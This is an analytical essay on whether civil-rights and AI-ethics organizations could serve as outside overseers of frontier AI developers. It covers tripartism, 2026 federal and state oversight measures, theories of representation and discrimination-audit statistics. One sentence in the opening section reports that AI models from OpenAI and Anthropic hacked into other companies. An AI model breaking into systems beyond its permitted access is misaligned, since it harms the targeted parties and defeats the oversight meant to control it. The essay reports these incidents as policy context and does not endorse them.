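# Civil-rights and AI ethics organizations as overseers of frontier AI developers

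## Frontier developers, outside overseers and the organizations in question

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, where a single model can write software, draft a contract or operate a web browser. The usual American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. These companies largely decide for themselves how careful to be. Their main public commitment is a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all work in roughly the same way. The developer names a capability, such as giving real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. It then tests new models against the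 threshold and promises tighter security or a delayed release if a model crosses it. The same company writes the policy, runs most of the tests and can revise the thresholds later.

An overseer, as the term is used here, is an outside organization with a recognized power to inspect a developer, negotiate with it or take it to court. Two kinds of organization already watch technology companies on the public's behalf. Civil-rights organizations fight discrimination against protected groups through members, lawyers or a coalition. Algorithmic-justice organizations do research and advocacy on harms from automated systems. Whether either kind should oversee frontier developers depends a good deal on which dangers the oversight is meant to address.

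Present harms are injuries from AI systems already in use. Suppose a landlord's screening software rejects Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same rental history. An applicant who lost an apartment can complain, and an investigator can count the decisions. Catastrophic-capability risks are the chance that a model's abilities will lead to mass harm through weapons, cyberattack or loss of human control. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an apparent ability to find security holes in the world's software. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve soon called in the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about it, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*. No victim had come forward, and only people with access to the model could judge how much harm it might cause. The two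 categories can overlap. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three such incidents with its own models, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

### Tripartism

The best-known case for giving outside groups real power over companies comes from Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist. Under what they called tripartism, a public-interest group joins the regulator and the company as a third party with its own powers. They set out the idea in an article, *Tripartism* (1991), and then in a chapter of a general book on regulation.

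In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite started from a worry about regulators who get along with the companies they regulate. They borrowed a pollution example from the political scientist John Scholz, in which a company and a regulator each choose whether to cooperate. The example uses annual figures.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies in good faith** | 100 tons of sulfur removed; company pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; company pays $4 million |
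| **Company evades** | 50 tons removed; company pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; company pays $3 million |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The company saves money by evading whatever the regulator does, and the regulator removes more sulfur by being strict whatever the company does. So the company evades and the regulator is strict (bottom right), although both prefer the top left. They can escape this if the same people expect to keep meeting. The regulator can then cooperate until the company cheats, punish it until it complies again, and then forgive it, which makes good faith the better choice for the company.

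Long acquaintance also leads to capture, where the regulator comes to see things as the company does. An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies had found that regulation was more cooperative and less prosecutorial where an agency dealt with few companies in a single industry, where the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, and where many inspectors had come from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite pointed out that this could be evidence of healthy cooperation or of capture, because the same conditions favor both. The standard remedies, rotating inspectors and narrowing their discretion, also destroy the relationship that made cooperation possible.

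They modeled capture as a weight, here called w, that the regulator places on the company's interests. The regulator's payoff becomes (1 − w) times the public's payoff plus w times the company's. As an illustration, suppose every 25 tons of sulfur removed is worth $1 million to the public. When the company evades, leniency is then worth 2 − 3w to the regulator and enforcement 3 − 6w, and leniency wins once w passes one third. No bribe need change hands, since friendships and well-prepared submissions can shift the weight too. (A little sympathy can even do good, in their view, if it stops a regulator from piling demands on a company that is already cooperating.)

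A third party changes the price. If any one of several groups can enforce the law when the regulator won't, the company has to win over every one of them as well as the regulator. With N groups, each as hard to win over as the regulator, harmful capture costs N + 1 times as much. Ayres and Braithwaite would give the group three powers:

- access to all the information the regulator has;
- a seat at the table when the regulator and the company make their deals;
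- the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute.

Each of these depends on the others. In the model, a group that cannot tell whether a company is complying does best by attacking it every time, so secrecy produces the zealotry that companies complain about. The seat matters because a group can shape a solution during negotiations but can mostly only try to undo one in court. If the group has no right to sue, the others at the table have little reason to listen to it. All of this presupposes a regulator and a statute, because Ayres and Braithwaite designed tripartism to enforce rules that a legislature has already settled.

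Ayres and Braithwaite wanted each democracy to pick, field by field, the group best able to "contest" the public interest behind a statute, and they did not insist that it represent the public or be free of private interests. Their model was the trade union. Most Australian states had recently moved toward letting elected union safety representatives accompany inspectors, see the inspectors' reports and pursue enforcement themselves. To keep the chosen group honest, they wanted rival organizations ready to replace it and rivals inside it ready to replace its leaders. The notes to *Tripartism* mention two proposals for choosing one group over others legitimately. Parties could put their choices in their election platforms, or citizens could receive vouchers to assign to the groups they favor. Ayres and Braithwaite also warned that rights alone would fail where the weaker party had no power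 base and no information base, and part of their answer was public money for technical consultants.

Ayres and Braithwaite described their case for tripartism as purely theoretical. The one empirical study they discussed at any length, Scholz's comparison of workplace-safety enforcement in 34 American states, found that labor involvement was associated with less effective enforcement. They replied that bad enforcement may lead workers to complain, and that filing complaints is a very limited form of participation. Both replies are reasonable, but the study still provides no positive evidence for the theory. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that the scheme underrates the subtle ways in which interest groups bend regulation, so giving them powers is unlikely to serve the general welfare. Tripartism is therefore more useful here for describing the overseer's job than for showing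 that it can be done well.

### The candidates

The organizations in question differ most in how they are put together, and four types cover the main ones.

The NAACP, founded in 1909, is a membership federation. Individuals join it, mostly through local branches, and have some say in its leadership and policy. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights is a coalition of more than 240 organizations. Its Center for Civil Rights and Technology opened in September 2023 and concentrates on present harms: AI in hiring, housing, health care and the criminal legal system, along with data privacy and broadband access.

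Legal organizations work mainly through lawsuits and have clients, unlike federations, which have members. Two examples are the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the Legal Defense Fund, which began as the NAACP's legal arm and has been a separate organization since 1957.

Other research and advocacy organizations have no mass membership. They include the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini; the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru; and the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research institutes that began in New York. Their standing comes from their expertise and published work, and they have no body of members that can vote their leaders out.

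Because of these differences, no single type of organization looks suited to all three powers. A federation has the more obvious claim to a seat, litigators know how to use a right to sue, and a research institute is more likely to understand a technical file. The types also overlap in practice. The NAACP, for instance, has itself sued xAI.

### Who oversees frontier developers in late 2026

In May 2026, the Trump administration, which had rolled back its predecessor's AI oversight rules in January 2025, was reportedly planning to test frontier models before release. In *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight*, Data & Society welcomed government oversight as long overdue but objected to the reported plan. The proposed working group would include only government and industry representatives, leaving out independent researchers, civil society organizations, labor, consumer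 advocates, state regulators and the communities that AI systems affect. Data & Society warned that this risked formalizing collaboration with the companies under evaluation. It also wanted checks throughout development and use, such as audits and impact assessments, rather than only laboratory tests of a few models.

President Trump signed the resulting executive order on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners. The order gives public-interest groups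 no role. It rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license, protects what developers hand over with nondisclosure requirements, and creates no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government. This is far from tripartism, though the order's aim was narrower than general oversight. O'Brien's report on the signing noted that the White House publicly denied that it was overseeing all new models.

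The word "voluntary" also needs qualifying, because that same month the government used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market. It worked with the company on security before they returned. The government can evidently act forcefully, but it has been much less willing to explain its reasoning. On August 4 officials reviewed a draft of the voluntary framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, and Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. In September more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The Information reported that the administration still refused to release it (November 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

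A second federal arrangement came on September 29, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is not legally enforceable (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*), though Trump called it "morally binding" and its text leaves room for later legislation.

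In early December the companies agreed that by December 31 each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor that is hired by the company and reports to its board may well find real problems, but it is not a third player in the sense Ayres and Braithwaite meant. Trump has promised that the task force now handling the accord will "reach out" to public-interest groups, consumers, religious organizations and others, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence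 director Jay Clayton* (2026). That promise is the nearest thing public-interest groups have to an opening, but outreach would give them none of the three powers.

States have gone further and passed binding laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish frameworks, but they have only 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, which no other state does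 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

These laws give outsiders some information, which is a modest version of the first power. They do not give civil-rights organizations access to the regulator's files or a place in its negotiations, and in California it is up to the state attorney general to seek civil penalties. The laws also concentrate on severe incidents and largely leave discrimination to other statutes. Their future is uncertain. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws, and that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

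No one fills the role that Ayres and Braithwaite described, and giving it to a civil-rights or algorithmic-justice organization would be a new step. Whether that would be wise depends first on whom the organization represents and whether those people could remove it if it served them badly. The organization must be able to detect problems in a model that does thousands of different things as well as in a single hiring tool. It also needs access that a company cannot withdraw at will, and some means of enforcement when talking fails. Since an overseer tends to find the kind of harm it was set up to look for, the decision also depends on which risks the organization would miss.

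## Whom these organizations can claim to speak for

Civil-rights organizations often describe themselves as representatives. In *Our Tech, Our Future*, a collection by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, vice president of the Leadership Conference's technology center, warned companies that "civil rights advocates and the communities we represent" would remember the decisions companies make now. "Represent" could mean that the communities chose the advocates, that the communities can remove them, that the advocates have lived through the same troubles, or just that they work for the communities' benefit. An organization can represent people in any one of these senses without the others, and some senses justify much more power over a frontier developer than others do.

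### Four grounds for the claim

Most of the vocabulary for discussing representation comes from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, whose *The Concept of Representation* (1967) separated several ideas that people conflate in ordinary speech. As summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, authorization is how representatives get their position, such as by election. Accountability is constituents' ability to punish representatives who ignore them, usually by voting them out. Descriptive representation is resembling the people represented in looks, interests or experience. Substantive representation is acting on their behalf and for their good.

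Authorization and accountability are purely formal, so they don't measure how well someone serves people. An elected leader can do a terrible job and still hold office legitimately, and a lawyer nobody chose may do people a great deal of good. Pitkin preferred to define representation as acting in people's interest in a way that responds to them. By that standard, an advocate who never finds out what people want falls short, even if the cause is good.

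Accountability can mean facing punishment or merely having to give an explanation, as the political scientist Jane Mansbridge pointed out. She thought people often do better to choose someone who already wants what they want than to monitor someone who doesn't. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, who study international institutions, listed other pressures on unelected bodies, including funders who can withhold money, similar organizations that can judge their work, and the harm of a bad reputation. An AI research institute faces all of these pressures, but a tenant whose application was rejected by a screening program controls none of them.

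The best-known defense of resemblance is also Mansbridge's *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), which answers its title question with a "contingent yes". Mansbridge concedes that New Hampshire in the 1970s had the highest percentage of women legislators of any state, yet most of them did not see themselves as acting for women. But she argues that resemblance can help when a group mistrusts outsiders, because its members communicate better with someone like themselves. It can also help when a group's interests on an issue are "uncrystallized", meaning nobody has fully worked them out, because a person who shares the group's experience is more likely to come up with the right idea. Apart from any effect on policy, seeing members of a long-excluded group in office changes beliefs about who is able to rule and strengthens the group's attachment to the political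 system.

The interests of people affected by AI discrimination seem fairly uncrystallized, or not yet clearly formed. A rejected applicant may not know that software was involved in the decision, let alone what she would like done about it. Mansbridge thought that representatives' resemblance to the people they represent matters far more for deliberating to understand a problem than for adding up preferences. An organization's resemblance to the people it speaks for is therefore a better argument for giving it a seat in negotiations than for letting it sue in their name.

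Michael Saward, another political theorist, described representation in *The Representative Claim* (2006) as a claim that somebody makes to an audience, rather than simply a fact. The person making the claim portrays a constituency and presents someone, often themselves, as the right person to stand for it. The audience can reject either part. In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader, Michael Howard, portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration, but the result did not support that portrayal. Saward called this kind of rejection "reading back". He also warned that people who make such claims can silence those they describe by taking over their voice. In the abstract of his later work *Making Representations*, he held that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under the right conditions.

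When a coalition writes to Congress about people whom biased software has harmed, its audience is a handful of legislators. The people it describes may never learn of the letter, and so may never have a chance to dispute its claims about them.

### What the four types of organization can show

The NAACP comes closest to an elected body. Under its constitution (2025), 21 of its 64 directors come from the regions, seven from youth units, 21 from at-large elections and three from the annual convention, and the board picks the other 12. An eligible member can get onto the at-large ballot with 300 members' signatures. Local units elect delegates to the convention, which sets policy for the coming year. The board can reject a convention decision by a two-thirds vote, but the question then goes to a referendum of the units. Small branches have an outsized say, since a branch of 100 members gets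 four delegates and a branch of 2,500 gets ten.

NAACP members have less power to remove leaders than to choose them. Most directors serve three-year terms, during which only the board can remove them, for cause, by a two-thirds vote after a hearing. Any twenty members can file the complaint that starts the process. A member who takes an internal dispute to court automatically loses membership and owes the other side's legal costs, whoever wins. Branch officers face more regular elections. Under the NAACP's *Election Procedures*, local units begin choosing new leaders in August of every even-numbered year.

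The NAACP's convention is also a slow way for members to instruct the organization on AI. A new policy normally has to win a vote in a local unit and reach the national office by May 1, although the NAACP's constitution allows for emergencies, but frontier developers release models all year. Even a faultless election authorizes the NAACP to speak only for its members, and most applicants whom a hiring tool rejects presumably haven't joined.

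The Leadership Conference also has members, but they are organizations, about 240 of them. Its press release, *New Poll Shows Overwhelming Support for Policies Preventing AI Discrimination and Bias*, describes it as a coalition "charged by its diverse membership" with protecting the rights of all persons in the United States, who number well over 300 million. Someone who wants the coalition to change course has to work through one of its member groups.

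That route does seem to work, but slowly. In May, Hendrix asked Montoya-Boyer where she was following the fights over data centers (*The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI*, 2026). She replied that her center was "a little bit new" to the subject and was trying to respond to its growing coalition. It worked mostly at the federal level and followed local disputes through other groups. By then, the NAACP was suing xAI over gas turbines near Memphis, and residents in several states had been organizing on their own.

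Legal organizations have a narrower and stronger mandate. A client signs an agreement, can ask how the case is going and can fire the lawyer. But the mandate covers only that client's case, and a class action stretches it to cover thousands of people who never signed an agreement.

The research and advocacy organizations have no members to authorize them, but some can claim to resemble the people they speak for. Buolamwini and Gebru are both Black women, and each has studied how software performs on people who look like them. The resemblance is only partial, because both also have doctorates in computing fields, unlike most people who lose their benefits to a faulty program. These organizations mostly rely on advocacy backed by research, which is a good basis for publishing criticism of OpenAI but a weak one for settling with OpenAI on other people's behalf.

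### Lawyers and the parents they represented

Derrick Bell worked on school desegregation at the Legal Defense Fund from 1960 to 1966 and later became a Harvard law professor. In *Serving Two Masters* (1976), he argued that civil-rights lawyers kept demanding racially balanced schools after many of the Black parents they represented had come to care more about how well the schools taught their children.

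The parents had little control over the suits from the start. A local attorney would explain to an NAACP branch what rights *Brown v. Board of Education* had given its members, interested parents would sign retainers, and in most cases the national staff would draft or approve the complaint. Many suits lasted so long that the original plaintiffs had left school before the cases ended. Bell described a case of his own, in which a group from Leake County, Mississippi, asked him in 1961 to help reopen a Black school that the county had closed. He told them that the NAACP and the Legal Defense Fund no longer fought for better separate schools, but that they could probably get help if they sued to desegregate the whole system, which they later did.

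In the early years of school desegregation cases, lawyers and parents mostly wanted the same thing, but by the 1970s they often didn't. In Boston in 1975, almost two dozen Black community leaders asked for better teaching and for less busing into the poorest and most violent white districts. The NAACP's lawyers listened, then filed a plan with far more busing than the court eventually approved. In Atlanta, where 82 percent of the school system's pupils were Black, lawyers for the local NAACP branch negotiated a compromise under which the schools would fully desegregate their staff but only partly desegregate their pupils, and the board would appoint Black administrators, including a superintendent. Several thousand members of the plaintiff class signed petitions in favor. The national NAACP removed the branch president who had supported the deal, and Legal Defense Fund lawyers appealed it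 on behalf of local residents who disagreed.

The Atlanta case weakens the claim that membership makes the NAACP answerable to the people it serves. The local branch was the part of the organization closest to the parents, and the national office overruled it.

Nathaniel Jones, then the NAACP's general counsel, told Bell that it would be absurd to poll every Black person before filing a lawsuit, and that the school boards on the other side didn't poll anyone either. He saw his job as asking for what the Supreme Court had said the Constitution required. He thought trading those rights for short-term gains would amount to a plea bargain for school systems that had broken the law.

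Jones had a point. A constitutional right would be worth little if it lapsed whenever most of its holders lost interest in it. Bell also picked cities where the conflict had come into the open, so his examples cannot show what most Black parents in the country thought. But Jones's answer justifies bringing a suit more than it justifies the choice of remedy, which is what people in Boston and Atlanta were arguing about. An organization negotiating with a frontier developer would constantly face the same choice. For example, a woman wrongly screened out by a hiring tool may want her application reconsidered, while the organization acting for her would rather set a precedent.

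### Whose problems get the attention

Bell described a conflict between an organization and its clients, while the political scientist Dara Strolovitch asked which of their constituents advocacy groups work hardest for. For *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007), she surveyed 286 national organizations representing women, racial minorities or low-income people, and interviewed forty officials. In *Thinking Intersectionally about the Relationship between Economic and Political Power*, she counted more than 1,000 progressive organizations of this kind by 2007.

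The Scholars Strategy Network's *Can Advocacy Groups Speak for the Most Disadvantaged?* reports that advocacy organizations were substantially less active on issues affecting people with more than one disadvantage, such as poor women, than on issues affecting their better-off members. Women's organizations, for example, worked more on affirmative action in higher education than on welfare reform. The gap did not depend on how many people an issue affected, since groups gave priority to issues such as access to elite professions even where low wages hurt many more of their constituents. They rarely went to court for anyone, but they were more likely to do so for their advantaged subgroups. They also put less energy into coalitions on behalf of the worst-off, though coalitions are well suited to helping people who fall between two organizations' concerns. LSE's *How interest group advocacy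 is shaped by state policy environments* describes later research that found a similar preference for mainstream issues in state-level groups' 2010–2011 agendas.

Strolovitch did not think the groups were cynical. Many wanted to do better, and some had adopted what she called affirmative advocacy, which meant using decision rules that moved the problems of the worst-off up the agenda, keeping close ties with state and local groups, and putting people from disadvantaged communities on their staff and boards. She also stressed that parties and legislators had often ignored these communities altogether, so even an imperfect advocate was a gain.

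Strolovitch's survey predates AI Now, DAIR and the other AI institutes and may not describe them, but it suggests that an overseer of AI might neglect the people least able to complain. People affected by software that ranks applicants for professional jobs have much more time, money and connections to the groups that might complain about it than people who lose disability benefits because of software. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026) mentions wrongly terminated benefits and biased tenant screening alongside its policy demands. That is somewhat encouraging, but Strolovitch measured what groups spent their effort on, and mentioning a problem in a letter takes very little effort. A statute that gave an organization power over developers could reasonably require it to adopt some of her decision rules in return.

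### Who pays

Funders can influence an organization, and most of them are not the people it speaks for. Nonprofit Quarterly's *In Whose Interest* reported on a survey of national advocacy groups that drew about 368 replies. A majority of the groups saw giving money as the main requirement of membership, but the groups got most of their funding from foundations and major donors. Bell had noticed the same thing in the 1970s. He quoted a 1974 article in which Jack Greenberg, who ran the Legal Defense Fund, admitted that contributors might ask for some cases and not others but insisted that they had little or no effect on what the lawyers did. The education researcher Ron Edmonds was more critical, saying that civil-rights attorneys "answer to a miniscule constituency while serving a massive clientele."

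Corporate donors are a sharper worry, and critics usually cite the dispute over net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies should treat all internet traffic alike. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission was deciding whether to enforce it by regulating broadband much as it regulates telephone service. The NAACP, the National Urban League and other civil-rights organizations opposed this, as did the big broadband companies. Critics pointed out that several of the organizations had accepted donations from those companies. The organizations replied that heavy regulation would discourage companies from building networks in poor and minority neighborhoods, and they denied that donors set their positions.

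A list of gifts can't show who was right, because companies also give to groups that already agree with them. Color of Change and the National Hispanic Media Coalition argued for the stronger rules, so the public heard both views. That is roughly the competition among groups that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted. It would not protect anyone if the only organization overseeing Google also took Google's money. The NAACP's constitution allows annual corporate memberships, so an overseer's rules would have to cover both gifts and dues. Public funding would also help.

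### What the polls can and cannot show

If an organization has few members and influential donors, opinion surveys offer another way to check whether it speaks for people. The Leadership Conference commissioned one in May 2026. *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias* (Voss 2026) reported that 75 percent of American adults favored requiring companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing to prove that their systems do not discriminate. Support was 81 percent among Democrats and 72 percent among Republicans. The coalition cited the poll in its letter to Congress under the words "Public opinion is clear."

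It probably is on that one policy, at least in broad outline, but the results by race are much less certain. The pollster interviewed 1,000 adults from an online panel that people join by choice, plus 100 extra people from each of four minority groups. The margins below are the usual 95 percent margins of error for random samples of the same size.

| Group | Interviews | Favor proof of non-discrimination | Favor bias testing before use | Rough margin |
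|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 774 | 75% | 67% | ±3.5 points |
| Black | 252 | 81% | 69% | ±6 points |
| Latino | 262 | 69% | 69% | ±6 points |
| Asian American | 168 | 63% | 59% | ±7.5 points |
| Indigenous | 134 | 76% | 57% | ±8.5 points |

The real uncertainty is larger because the results are weighted, the opt-in panel is not a random sample, and Voss put some questions to only part of the sample. The six-point gap between Black and white respondents on the first question may therefore be chance. The 18-point gap between Black and Asian American respondents is harder to attribute to chance, and it illustrates that "communities of color" do not have a single opinion for a coalition to voice. Latino and Asian American respondents were also somewhat less keen than white respondents on proof of non-discrimination.

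The wording also limits what the results show. Respondents marked which proposals on a list they favored, but they were not asked what they would give up for them or whether they wanted a civil-rights organization to check the proof. The closest measure of trust is about elections. Navigator Research (2026) asked registered voters which four people or groups they most trusted to look out for voters' interests in elections, and civil-rights leaders were among the top choices, along with state and local elected officials. That trust is an asset, but it may not extend to judging an AI model.

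All three of the poll's published questions were about discrimination, so it could not show whether people worry more about bias, unemployment or catastrophe. Other surveys from the same summer don't settle the question either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a better sample, a probability-based panel of 1,320 adults, and broke the answers down by party, age and use of AI, but not by race or income. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) gives results by race for 1,007 likely voters, but its 185 Black and 55 Hispanic respondents are so few that the margins of error are at least 7 and 13 points.

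Black or low-income Americans may put present harms first and regard catastrophe as a worry for better-off people, as both sides of the AI debate sometimes assume, but these polls can't confirm it. An organization that ranked the risks on its constituents' behalf would mostly be relying on its own judgment.

### Harms without a constituency

These organizations have the strongest claim to speak for people whom an AI system has already harmed. Such a person can hire a lawyer, join a branch, complain about the branch, or say publicly that the advocates have misrepresented her. But if a model could help someone build a pathogen, the people at risk would include nearly everyone, in every country. None of them has yet had an experience that would make someone who shared it a good representative of them, and hardly any belong to the NAACP or to a group in the Leadership Conference. The coalition's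 stated purpose is to protect all persons in the United States, but most of those persons have had no chance to accept or refuse its protection, and the promise doesn't extend to people in other countries.

Civil-rights and AI ethics organizations have no mandate to speak for everyone affected by AI, but neither does anyone else. The public did not elect the developers or the research groups that focus on catastrophic risk. Legislatures come closest, but each represents only its own country.

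Almost everyone wants to avoid a man-made pandemic, but that shared aim seems to only partly remove an overseer's need for a mandate. Mansbridge's idea of choosing an agent who already shares one's aims would, if it applied fully here, leave only the overseer's competence in question. But people who agree about the pandemic can still disagree about how long a developer should hold back a useful medical model because of a small chance that it could cause one, or how much secrecy to accept in the testing. Whoever settles those questions decides for many people who would have answered differently.

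A legislature could supply some of the missing authority. Tripartism does not require the third party to be representative, so Congress could appoint a civil-rights organization to help enforce anti-discrimination laws where AI is involved, and replace the organization if it did the job badly. The appointment would cover only those laws, so the organization would have no say over when a model is too dangerous to release unless Congress added that power.

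## How a discrimination audit works and what it can test in a general-purpose model

An organization that Congress appointed to help enforce anti-discrimination law would first have to find discrimination, usually through a discrimination audit. The audit tests whether a system treats people differently by race, sex, disability or another protected trait, or produces unequal results for groups defined by those traits. For example, hiring software treats people differently if it marks down a résumé because of the applicant's name. Even if the software has no access to names, it may still have a disparate impact if it rejects anyone with a long commute. Disparate impact means that a rule that is neutral on its face produces unequal results for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended them.

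Much of the method comes from hiring, where an employer makes the same decision many times and keeps a record of each one.

### From a decision to a finding

An auditor begins by choosing a decision and the groups to compare, because "Is this software biased?" is too vague to measure. For example, the auditor can measure whether the software recommends Black applicants for a particular warehouse job less often than white applicants.

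The auditor then has to learn which group each applicant belongs to. Applicants can report this themselves, but many don't. Some auditors instead guess race from names and addresses, and will misidentify some people.

The auditor then calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who advance. Dividing that rate by the highest group's rate gives the selection-rate ratio, usually called the impact ratio. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, generally regards a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a threshold known as the four-fifths rule. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that this rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and the EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

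A low ratio can also be bad luck, so the auditor needs a test for chance. The common one compares the two selection rates, s₁ and s₂, using the number of applicants in each group, n₁ and n₂, and the selection rate p for both groups together:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

The denominator is the size of gap that chance would typically produce. If the software treated both groups alike, z would be above 1.96 or below -1.96 only about one time in 20. The two employers below have the same rates but very different numbers of applicants (z is shown without its sign).

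| | Large employer | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants who advance | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| White applicants who advance | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Typical gap from luck | 2.1 points | 15.1 points |
| z | 4.7 | 0.7 |

Both employers fall below four-fifths, but only the large one's gap is hard to explain by chance. The small employer's result doesn't show whether it is fair. At these rates, an auditor would need about 175 applicants in each group for z to reach 1.96. In very large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 10,000 applicants in each group, rates of 38 and 40 percent give a z of 2.9, although the ratio is 0.95, well above four-fifths. Auditors therefore usually look at both the ratio and z.

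Missing answers about race can make a result like this very uncertain. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a ratio could move if every applicant of unknown race belonged to the same group. Suppose another 200 people applied to the large employer without giving their race. If all 200 were Black, the Black selection rate could range from 25 percent (300 of 1,200) if none of them advanced to about 42 percent (500 of 1,200) if all did. With the white rate at 40 percent, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.04. Neither extreme is likely, but the auditor can't rule out a fairly wide range in between.

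Which decision is tested matters just as much. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found this in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using data from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on short online games. They obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, under an agreement that gave pymetrics no veto over the research. Across all the applications, the software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes.

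But federal guidelines measure discrimination job by job. When Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, 10.6 percent of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3 percent of positions and about 15 percent of applications. These figures include a correction for testing hundreds of positions at once, since a few would show adverse impact by chance. Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises to 17.6 percent. The games contained no names or other obvious signs of race, and pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

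A disparity of this kind can support a discrimination claim, but it doesn't decide the case. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, an employer can answer that its test is job-related and necessary to the business. The applicant can still win by showing that another procedure would have served the employer as well with a smaller disparity. A thorough auditor therefore looks for a less discriminatory alternative. The auditor might retrain the model without a suspect variable or move the cut-off score, then compare the new version's accuracy and impact ratio with the original's. If the new version picks equally good workers with a ratio of 0.9, the employer will struggle to justify keeping an original with a ratio of 0.75.

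Outsiders can rarely tell whether a less discriminatory version of a model exists. Even with millions of records, Bommasani and colleagues could not, because they could not see how pymetrics developed its models. They also had no independent measure of which applicants would have done the job well. To go further, an overseer would need the kind of access that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed for their third party.

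The last step is to report the result, and an auditor can do that without any legal power.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit in the field, measured how often three commercial programs made mistakes when guessing from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Dark-skinned women made up only 4.4 percent of one existing collection of test photographs and 7.4 percent of another, so a program could misclassify most of them and still have a high average accuracy.

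They built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Dark-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of it. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale. In April and May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. *Gender Shades* gives these error rates:

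| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The European parliaments might simply have published better photographs, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked the 437 South African portraits alone, which were of comparable quality to the European ones. The pattern held. Microsoft's program got 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women wrong and made no mistakes on anybody else. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin color alone might not be the cause, because it might go along with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the companies' training data.

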